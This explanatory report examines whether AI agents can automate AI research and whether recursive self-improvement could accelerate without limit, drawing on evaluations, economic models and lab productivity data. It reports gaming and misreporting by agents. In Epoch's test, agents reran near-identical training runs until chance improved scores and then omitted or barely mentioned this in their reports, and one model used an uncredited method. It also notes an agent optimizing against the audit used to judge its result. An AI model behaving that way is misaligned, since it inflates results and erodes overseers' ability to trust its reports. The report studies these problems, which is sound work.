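In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than itself. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's usual training, scores 72 percent. This is close to what people mean by AI improving its successor, but Sonnet 5 had been working to raise the early version's score on that same audit, so the comparison makes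 its results look better than they are.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that this success may not extend to alignment problems that lack a reliable test. Research on those problems could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, which could leave a laboratory wrongly confident that its next model is safe. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their results cover only faults that people already know how to measure.

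### Two unpublished questions

Much research starts with a question and no score for judging the answer. Kirgis and colleagues used "shadow evaluations" to test whether agents could do this kind of work. They give an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper and ask the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the question.

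They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. One was about describing and controlling the personalities that language models take on, and the other was about detecting when a table of data no longer resembles what a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had five days, later extended to six. It got $3,000 to spend on using the model and separate credit for experiments.

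The authors rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Viet Nguyen, who graded the second, objected that after trying a few signals without success, the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the question were too pessimistic, expecting the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

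The agents did much worse at deciding what to do. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, but the agents dropped them after small, weak experiments. In the threshold example, this would be like discarding half the candidates after one unreliable test. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. According to R&D World, the agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000.

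The agents also made poor use of feedback. Each could send drafts to a copy of the model acting as a referee, which never accepted one in fifteen rounds. The referee raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept the weak experiments. Kirgis and colleagues can't say how good the referee was, because it saw only bad papers and might have rejected good ones too.

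The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. R&D World notes that members of the core team had also publicly argued that rapid self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. Such bias could matter in a close decision, but the papers weren't close to acceptance, and both would have failed on length alone. Kirgis and colleagues published their reviews and repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software. The model failed in most of the same ways, except that it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with about 100 hours left.

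### Rediscovering a published method

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ran a test with a clearer measure of success. In the test, InnovationEval, agents try to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they haven't seen. The paper's technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time each, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the early results.

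Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and after the same amount of training time, the method itself produced a gain only 15 percent as large as SDPO's. Sol also seems to have copied what produced that gain from earlier methods. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Both agents overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 stated that this was the only purpose of its repeats. It gave them just a brief mention in its final report, and Sol left them out of its own. Someone would therefore have to check every result, which would take up some of the time the agents save.

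The models also had trouble making good ideas work. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was finishing the study, and both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score with a method based partly on SDPO, which it didn't credit, and Fable 5.1 tried SDPO but gave up after several bad results. In another run, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three models matched the original result.

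Matching SDPO is a demanding standard, though, because researchers publish the ideas that worked, and Epoch picked one of those. A typical human researcher with the same budget might also have failed to match it. The 15 percent measures how far the agents were from a good published result, but without a group of people attempting the same task, we can't tell how they compare with an ordinary researcher. R&D World reports that Anthropic deliberately limits Fable 5's help with advanced AI research. If those limits applied in Epoch's test, they may explain part of the model's poor result.

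### What peer review tested

Some AI-written papers have done better with reviewers. The Japanese company Sakana AI built AI Scientist-v2, which proposes an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. According to Kirgis and colleagues, three of the system's papers went to a workshop at a 2025 AI conference, where reviewers didn't know who had written them. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed in advance. Another company, Intology, reports that a language-research conference accepted for the main programme a paper by its system, Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

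Blind review avoids the bias that Kirgis and colleagues' graders may have had, but it is a noisy test. The NeurIPS organisers have twice sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed on a second try. If a mediocre paper has a 30 percent chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of three gets in is 66 percent:

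1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

With ten papers, the chance that at least one is accepted is 97 percent, and a company could announce that success without mentioning the rejections. Sakana's result is more informative because all three of its submissions are on record. But workshops have a lower standard than the main conference, and a reviewer with a few hours usually can't tell whether a finding is right. The acceptance shows that a machine could produce a paper that passed workshop review in 2025. It is weak evidence that the machine discovered anything useful to other researchers.

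### What the successes had in common

Agents can do badly even when they have a score to improve, as the agents in InnovationEval did. AlphaEvolve and the alignment agents had more than a score: they started from something that worked and could make progress in small steps. The alignment agents lost half an hour on a bad idea, and the leaderboard kept the best method so far, so they never had to judge for themselves whether to abandon a whole line of work. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to make that judgment and did so poorly.

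The standards also differed. Anthropic's agents had to beat an untrained model and a set of untested human ideas, while the agents that failed had to match finished research that had taken people months. If Chen, Wen and Kirchner had let their 28 researchers run experiments and revise their ideas for two days, Anthropic's agents might have had a smaller lead or none. So the gap between the successes and the failures is probably smaller than the headlines suggest.

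How much these failures matter for AI progress depends on how much of a laboratory's work resembles each kind of test. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development needs open-ended research and how much is steady improvement against a known measure. If most of it is steady improvement, agents could speed up development a great deal even if they never write a good conference paper.

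There is also very little evidence on open-ended work. It consists mainly of two research questions and one training technique, tried by a handful of models, and newer models had replaced most of those models within months. The tests are hard to repeat because one of the two unpublished papers is now public, and later models may learn its answer in training, as Astra apparently did with SDPO. Owen and Bye think recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have, so a failure in mid-2026 is weak evidence about models in 2027. In November 2026, Epoch AI (2026) tried the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on tasks from its staff's work, and neither met Epoch's standard for an employee.

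## Does a closed loop make progress speed up without limit?

Suppose AI systems do become as good at research as the people who now direct it. Each improved system could then do part of the work on the next, and progress might run away, or it might speed up for a while and settle down. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, had no doubt that it would run away. His argument, which Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes and takes apart, has four steps:

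1. An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Step 3 follows from the first two. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine, being a better designer than people, could build a better one, which gives one more generation. But an explosion needs a long series of generations, so the argument also needs the premise that each improvement makes the next at least as easy to reach. Good gave no reason why the tenth machine could improve on itself as easily as the first did.

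Chalmers calls his version of this premise the "proportionality thesis". It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He admits that it may fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10 percent gain leads to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. In that case every machine is better than its maker, but the whole series adds only about 21 percent:

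1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

Even if the thesis holds, it puts no limit on how long each step takes. Suppose every generation is 10 percent better than the last, but the first takes one year to build and each later one takes twice as long as the one before. Ten generations would take 1,023 years and make the machines 2.6 times as capable. Chalmers expects the later steps to be quick because he separately assumes that the machines will run on much faster hardware.

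Chalmers also shows that the argument doesn't depend on intelligence being a single thing. It requires only some ability, such as programming, that helps a system create other systems with more of the same ability. Other abilities would then improve rapidly only if they were linked to that one. He finds this link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

### Solomonoff's shrinking halving time

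Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the theory of how machines could learn, turned the idea into a pair of equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, noted that the cost of computing was halving about every four years, thanks to several thousand computer scientists. He reasoned that if machines doubled the size of that community, the cost would halve every two years instead. It would then be cheaper to add still more machines:

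dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173·c

Here c is the size of the research community, including machines, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on machine researchers, so at the starting price R = 0.1 would buy machines equal to a tenth of the original community each year. With the constant 0.173, computing power per dollar doubles every four years as long as c stays at 1.

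With R = 0.1, the community nearly doubles in five years and is about twelve times its original size after ten. By then the cost of computing is halving every four months. c goes to infinity after about 11 years. Spending a tenth as much only postpones this to about year 21.

Solomonoff wrote that infinite results usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he predicted growth of at least a hundredfold rather than an actual infinity. He recognized that his argument was weakest in assuming that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that they would find more.

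His second equation contains the premise missing from Good's argument, that a community of fixed size will cut costs by the same percentage every year, no matter how many of the easy improvements it has used up. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence against this from industries as different as farming and semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort.

### Three calculations

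A loop can return a share of each gain without running away. Let g be that share. If g is 0.5, a gain of 1 leads to a further gain of 0.5, then 0.25, and so on:

total gain = 1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

The total is 2 when g = 0.5 and 10 when g = 0.9. At g = 1 it grows without limit. This is the chain of improvements that Yudkowsky described when he and Hanson argued about Engelbart. When g is close to 1, a small error in measuring it changes the total a lot. If we know only that g is between 0.85 and 0.95, the total could be anywhere from about 7 to 20.

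Bottlenecks impose another limit. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 80 percent of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 days and runs about 3.6 times as fast:

speed-up = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so the speed-up can never exceed fivefold. Automating 95 percent of the work would raise the ceiling to twentyfold. The tasks automated last therefore set the ceiling. But a laboratory can sometimes avoid this limit by changing how it works, for instance by replacing one slow experiment with many quick simulations.

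The last calculation concerns what happens over time. Let A be the level of a technology, and let its improvement per unit of time be A raised to the power E:

dA/dt = A^E

If E = 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement, so A grows by the same percentage in each period. If E is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, and the percentage falls over time. If E is above 1, the percentage keeps rising.

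| Time | E = 0.8 | E = 1 | E = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 9 | 172 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 243 | 22,026 | infinite |

With E = 0.8, the growth rate drops to a third of its starting value by time 10. Cunningham and colleagues describe this kind of growth as "fizzling out", but the technology has still improved 243-fold by then. At time 1 the three columns are almost the same, so we can't tell from a short record of rapid progress whether E is above or below 1.

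### Two paths through the loop

Cunningham and colleagues apply this framework to AI. In their model, A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less compute to train a model of a given ability. By one measure, training a model to the level of GPT-2 became about 700 times more efficient between 2019 and 2026.

A gain in efficiency affects later gains in two ways. One is direct, because past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find. The other runs through the models. More efficient training produces more capable models, and these help with the search for further efficiency. The second path has two links, so its strength is their product:

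E = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research)

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change that follows from a 1 percent change in something else. Suppose a 1 percent gain in efficiency directly raises the pace of discovery by 0.5 percent and also makes models 2 percent more capable, and each 1 percent of capability raises the pace by 0.2 percent. Then E = 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9, and progress slows unless the laboratory adds people or chips. If models become more useful to researchers, so that each 1 percent of capability raises the pace by 0.3 percent, E becomes 1.1. A laboratory's progress could therefore go from slowing to accelerating without any sudden jump in what its models can do.

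### Fifteen percent a point

Nobody has measured all of these effects. Cunningham and colleagues therefore worked out how large the least-known one, the effect of capability on research, would have to be. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a capability index compiled by Epoch AI, and asked when an extra point would lead to at least one more:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They take this to mean that 1 percent more effort eventually yields 1 percent more efficiency.
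2. Among past models, doubling the training compute added about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling efficiency would do the same.
3. On that slope, one more point takes about 15 percent more efficiency, and so about 15 percent more research effort.

Acceleration therefore sustains itself if each additional point a model scores makes research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

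To estimate the actual figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Anthropic released Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey published with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent per point, compounded (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Meeting the threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

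At 9 percent, each point leads to a little under 0.6 of another. By the formula for g, feedback this strong would make the effect of an outside improvement more than double and then level off. Because 9 percent is below 15 percent, Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

The 9 percent figure could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. That estimate also covers only the work people do, and research needs compute too. If researchers make up a third of the inputs, as one estimate of training costs suggests, making them four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6, which works out to 3 percent a point instead of 9.

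But 9 percent is also an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those last eight added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. So the loop may have crossed the threshold recently, despite the lower average. Only a series of measurements on successive models could show whether it has, and nobody has published one.

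Progress that crosses the threshold might not stay above it, either. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves some parts of training until the other parts limit overall progress. A kernel that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can get at most twice as fast. METR found a similar pattern when it had agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents made cheap gains at first, but these levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

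AI could also get better faster and faster at the narrow skills that improve algorithms, but not at much else. Software and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, might improve quickly while messier fields lagged. This is Chalmers' point about linked abilities, so runaway progress on AI benchmarks wouldn't necessarily bring runaway economic growth.

### How delay limits the speed

An improved model can't help with research until its developers have trained it, tested it and put it to work. Burtsev (2026) includes this delay in a model of the loop in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder, and calls the result the reproduction number. Gains grow from one cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

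In Burtsev's model, the delay limits how fast gains can grow but doesn't affect whether they grow. A gain can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in the time one cycle takes. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and a delay of half a year, a gain takes at least 3.6 years to double. More researchers and chips can't get past that limit unless they shorten the cycle. A delay slows growth in a loop that amplifies gains, whereas it can cause wild swings in a loop that corrects errors.

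If all the feedback passes through a fixed delay, capability can't reach infinity in finite time, because today's progress depends on the system of half a year ago, which was finite. Stories that end in infinity usually assume that the delay shrinks too. Chalmers quotes a version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996, in which computers double in speed after two years, again after one year, then after six months, and so on:

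2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

If building and testing a new computer always takes at least three months, an infinite number of generations would take forever. Progress could still be very fast, but it would never become infinite.

Burtsev points out that fast progress alone is not evidence of self-amplification, so METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up is compatible with a reproduction number above or below 1.

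A loop that stays below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. In Burtsev's reference case with no feedback, AI reaches a human-level mark after 24 years and a superhuman one after 96. Weak feedback that never crosses the threshold shortens these times to 21 and 74 years. With the strongest feedback he tried, AI passes both marks within five years. Its reproduction number then falls below 1 again, because Burtsev assumes a fixed limit that makes research harder as AI approaches it. He took the 24 years from surveys of experts and chose the feedback strengths to show different kinds of behaviour, so the dates aren't forecasts.

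His model also covers laboratories that learn from one another. Suppose each of three laboratories gets back 0.7 of its own gains and 0.2 of each rival's. None could sustain acceleration alone, but their combined reproduction number is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1. This gives some support to Hanson's view that tools improve across a whole community, though he used it to argue against runaway growth in a single team.

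### Do ideas run out faster than researchers multiply?

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) makes the most direct case for runaway progress with a fixed stock of chips. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then accelerates if doubling the research effort eventually more than doubles efficiency, which means the return to research is greater than 1.

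Eth and Davidson argue that the evidence on past algorithms makes such a return plausible, but that evidence is thin. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up from the same research group, says both papers draw heavily on a single set of estimates. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a related paper by Davidson and a co-author, a reader corrected one of the ranges it had cited to 0.82–2.42. That range includes values at which progress would die out and values at which it would speed up without limit. Cunningham and colleagues use a rough value of 1, which is the border between the two outcomes.

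The same reader doubted that a thousand copies of one AI researcher would do the work of a thousand people, because copies share blind spots, while people have different training and disagree with one another. The co-author replied that a company hiring a thousand more engineers has to accept weaker candidates as it goes, but each copy is as good as the first. Both points seem right, and which matters more probably depends on whether the research is short of labour or of new ideas.

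François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made a broader objection in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that what a mind can achieve depends largely on its surroundings and on the tools of its civilization, so improving the brain alone would achieve little. He also pointed out that self-improving systems already exist, including science. Scientists use existing knowledge to produce more, and their numbers and funding have grown exponentially, yet he judged scientific progress to be roughly linear.

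Yudkowsky replied that better brains matter, since people have achieved vastly more than chimpanzees on the same planet, and that the world economy has grown exponentially, not linearly. Neither the economy nor the history of science settles the question. The economy grew with the help of more people and capital, so its growth was not self-sustaining in the sense used here. The history of science is good evidence that discoveries get harder, but it is little evidence about a loop that also improves the researchers, because scientists have always had the same human brains.

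Hardware provides another argument against Chalmers' thesis. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a later critique, the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. But as hardware improved exponentially, performance at chess, Go and weather prediction improved only linearly.

How discouraging this is depends on how performance is measured. In chess, each extra 200 Elo points roughly triples a player's odds of winning, so if the rating rises steadily, the odds grow exponentially. Chalmers had warned that his argument could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another. For AI research, the useful measure is how much each gain speeds up the next, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

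### Are there enough chips to test the ideas?

Even an unlimited number of researchers would need computers for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs and the rest on experiments. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 100 while the number of chips stays the same. If careful thought can partly replace experiments, and labour and compute contribute equally, output rises tenfold, the square root of 100. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing and the chips are already fully used, output doesn't rise at all.

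In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which case is closer to the truth by examining how AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute as relative prices changed. A company that readily switches to whichever is cheaper can probably replace one with the other. Their basic analysis suggested that companies could substitute one for the other, but the result reversed when they assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

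Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. The same chips can therefore run more experiments each year, and training runs can get shorter, which would weaken the limit Burtsev describes as well. This is a good reply if results from small experiments carry over to large models.

There is some evidence that closed loops often don't make progress speed up without limit. A study by Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimates that algorithmic progress has been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new methods mainly help large models, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips will benefit less and less from them. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found methods that suit large models because they kept buying more chips, and might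 look for different methods if they couldn't buy more.

In practice the number of chips isn't fixed, because revenue from better models buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as another feedback path, which could sustain acceleration even if better algorithms alone could not. They expect it to be slower because it runs through the economy.

### Which numbers are measured

The calibration combines some reasonably solid estimates with others that are close to guesses.

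| Quantity | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of compute on capability | About 4.5 points per doubling | Measured across many models |
| Effect of efficiency on capability | The same | Assumed |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 2.5 to 10 times a year for the largest models | Outside estimates that disagree |
| Growth in staff and chips | 2 to 3 times and about 3.3 times a year | Outside estimates |
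| Share of research spending that goes on running AI | Unknown | No published data |
| Effect of capability on research | About 9 percent a point | Staff opinions and a rough division |
| How far labour can replace compute | Unknown | Conflicting results |
| Strength of feedback in Burtsev's scenarios | Various | Chosen as illustrations |

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency growth differ enough to change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth when every stage of training is counted. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold from 15 percent a point to about 7 percent, which is below the 9 percent estimate. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding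 models had grown 100-fold in six months.

AI companies could narrow this range. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a company gives its teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

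## How much is AI speeding up AI development now?

Whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how much AI already helps the people who build it, and the calculations so far rely on guesses about this. AI companies now publish a good deal on the subject, but they mostly report things that are easier to observe than progress, such as lines of code or finished tasks. These can rise a lot without bringing the next model any sooner.

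### Lines of code

Google reported in 2026 that AI generates 75 percent of its new code. Anthropic reported that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company merges into its shared codebase. These figures show that engineers at both companies use the tools heavily, but they don't measure how much faster the engineers work. An engineer who describes each function to a model, waits, and corrects the result could produce code that is 80 percent machine-written and work no faster than before.

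A high AI share of code is also compatible with people writing as much as ever, because the total can grow. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If Claude wrote 80 percent of that, people wrote the other 20 percent, which is 1.6 times the old daily total.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the eightfold figure to estimate how much more research each person gets done. If lines of code are as valuable as they were before 2025 and code is no more verbose, every economic model he tried gave a more than twofold uplift from coding agents alone.

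For a simple version of this calculation, suppose that coding and the rest of a researcher's work contribute equally to output, and that more of one can partly make up for less of the other. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If coding contributes only a third, output doubles. But if half of the new lines are padding, useful code has risen only fourfold, and output is multiplied by 2 in the first case and about 1.6 in the second.

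The assumption about quality is the weak point, because a model can write long code with almost no effort from the person who asked for it. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no human reviewer did.

### Timing developers

A better method is to time people with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to shorten the work by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had shortened it by 20 percent.

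The slowdown is mostly of historical interest. The trial was small, the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent, and the developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old. The gap between how long the work took and how long developers thought it took matters more. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developer thought it had taken 80, which overestimates their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

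METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new data from a follow-up trial. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, though neither result ruled out zero effect. In the follow-up, 30 to 50 percent of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, a problem the first trial had largely avoided. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helps most, so the trial likely understated the gain. METR decided to change the design. As the tools improve, it gets harder to find developers willing to work without them for comparison.

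He and colleagues (July 2026) studied a much larger group of 802 developers. Their merged work doubled, and human review became the limit. Suppose, for example, that each change takes six hours to write and two to review, so a person working alone completes five in a 40-hour week. If AI cuts the writing to two hours, they complete ten, and review takes up half the week. Even if the writing took no time, review would limit them to 20. Doubled output is a large gain, but merged work is a count of changes, and ten small fixes may be worth less than five large ones.

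### What staff say the tools are worth

Most claims of very large gains come from self-reports. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Nobody knows whether the respondents overestimated as much as the sixteen programmers in that trial, but if they did, the true figure for March 2026 would be about 1.3.

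Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures. In informal Slack polls, those using its most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains are not the same as gains for the company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

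OpenAI asked a better question. It asked 101 research staff what their team would give up to keep its best coding agents for three months, as iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports. The median answer was 40 percent of the team's people or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 people without them, the agents multiply the staff by about 1.7:

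1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7

This is also an opinion, and nobody had to make the trade. But people were weighing the tools against something whose value they know, and their answer is far below 12.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which came out on 18 November, gives figures for agents' success at real work inside the company. From March to October, the estimated share of tasks that agents finished on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success varied widely with the kind of work:

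| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. A mistake in this code can affect every request, whereas an agent monitoring a training run mainly has to notice when something looks wrong.

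These are better data than code counts because they come from work that researchers wanted done. But researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed as the models improved. If researchers learned to give agents only the tasks that agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the model stayed the same. If they started handing over harder tasks, the figures would understate the improvement.

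A success rate also has to be converted into time. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person does the whole task after a failure. The expected time is:

- at 23 percent success: 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 ≈ 2.8 hours
- at 46 percent success: 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours

Doubling the success rate raises the speed-up from about 1.07 to 1.4. If checking takes an hour and a half, the person spends 3.1 hours even at a 46 percent success rate and would finish sooner working alone. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can still contain mistakes that need substantial correction, so checking probably often takes a long time.

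The amount of agent work has grown much faster than the success rate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each OpenAI researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays a day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher used $2,400 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $580,000 over 240 working days, which is more than many engineers earn. These figures show how much agent work and computing OpenAI is willing to use, but they don't measure what that work produces.

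OpenAI's September report also found that each active experimenter was running more experiments than at any time since records began in January 2025. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the rise coincided with both heavier use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and more available computing power, so it's hard to tell how much of the increase the agent caused.

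For the November report, OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. Researchers on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they worked out some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. This is a small sign of change, and it fits the shadow evaluations, in which agents handled the engineering well but chose their research directions badly.

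### What OpenAI means by "High"

OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first externally released model to reach the "High" level for self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. Under the 2025 version, a model reaches High if its effect, compared with what OpenAI researchers had in 2024, is like giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

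In an internal poll, OpenAI asked 28 researchers to choose between its latest internal model and a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model, and 27 chose the latest model, Infobae reports. The result is so lopsided that the small sample hardly matters. But a researcher may prefer an assistant that answers at once and never needs managing, even if the engineer would contribute more by the end of the year. The task success rates are a useful check on the poll, since an engineer who completed a quarter of their assigned serving code would not usually be considered very capable.

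The framework's High level is defined by how much a model helps individual researchers. The company's overall pace is a criterion only at the next level, Critical, so a model can reach High without the company making progress any faster. One way for a model to reach Critical is to bring about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

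### How METR measured a whole laboratory

METR tried to measure the pace of AI development at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied unreleased models' scores, computing figures and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for such work, though the companies give it access to their models.

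METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. If D is 150 and s is 0.2, models with capabilities of 150, 155, 160 and 165 score 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent. The raw score rises by less each time, though each model is five points more capable than the last. Fitting scores from many models and benchmarks together recovers the equal steps in capability and allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks.

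METR then estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to long extracts in the newsletter thezvi. Overall, METR's staff thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

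The wider range is the better guide, because a confidence interval covers the scatter in the scores but not the choice of method. Eric Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate varied more widely across the methods METR tried. One such choice is where to put the bend in the fitted line. When Anthropic fitted lines to its index in the spring of 2026, a bend at Claude Opus 4.5 gave a speed-up of about 1.9. A bend at Opus 4.6, released a few months later, gave more than 4, but left very few models to determine the slope after the bend.

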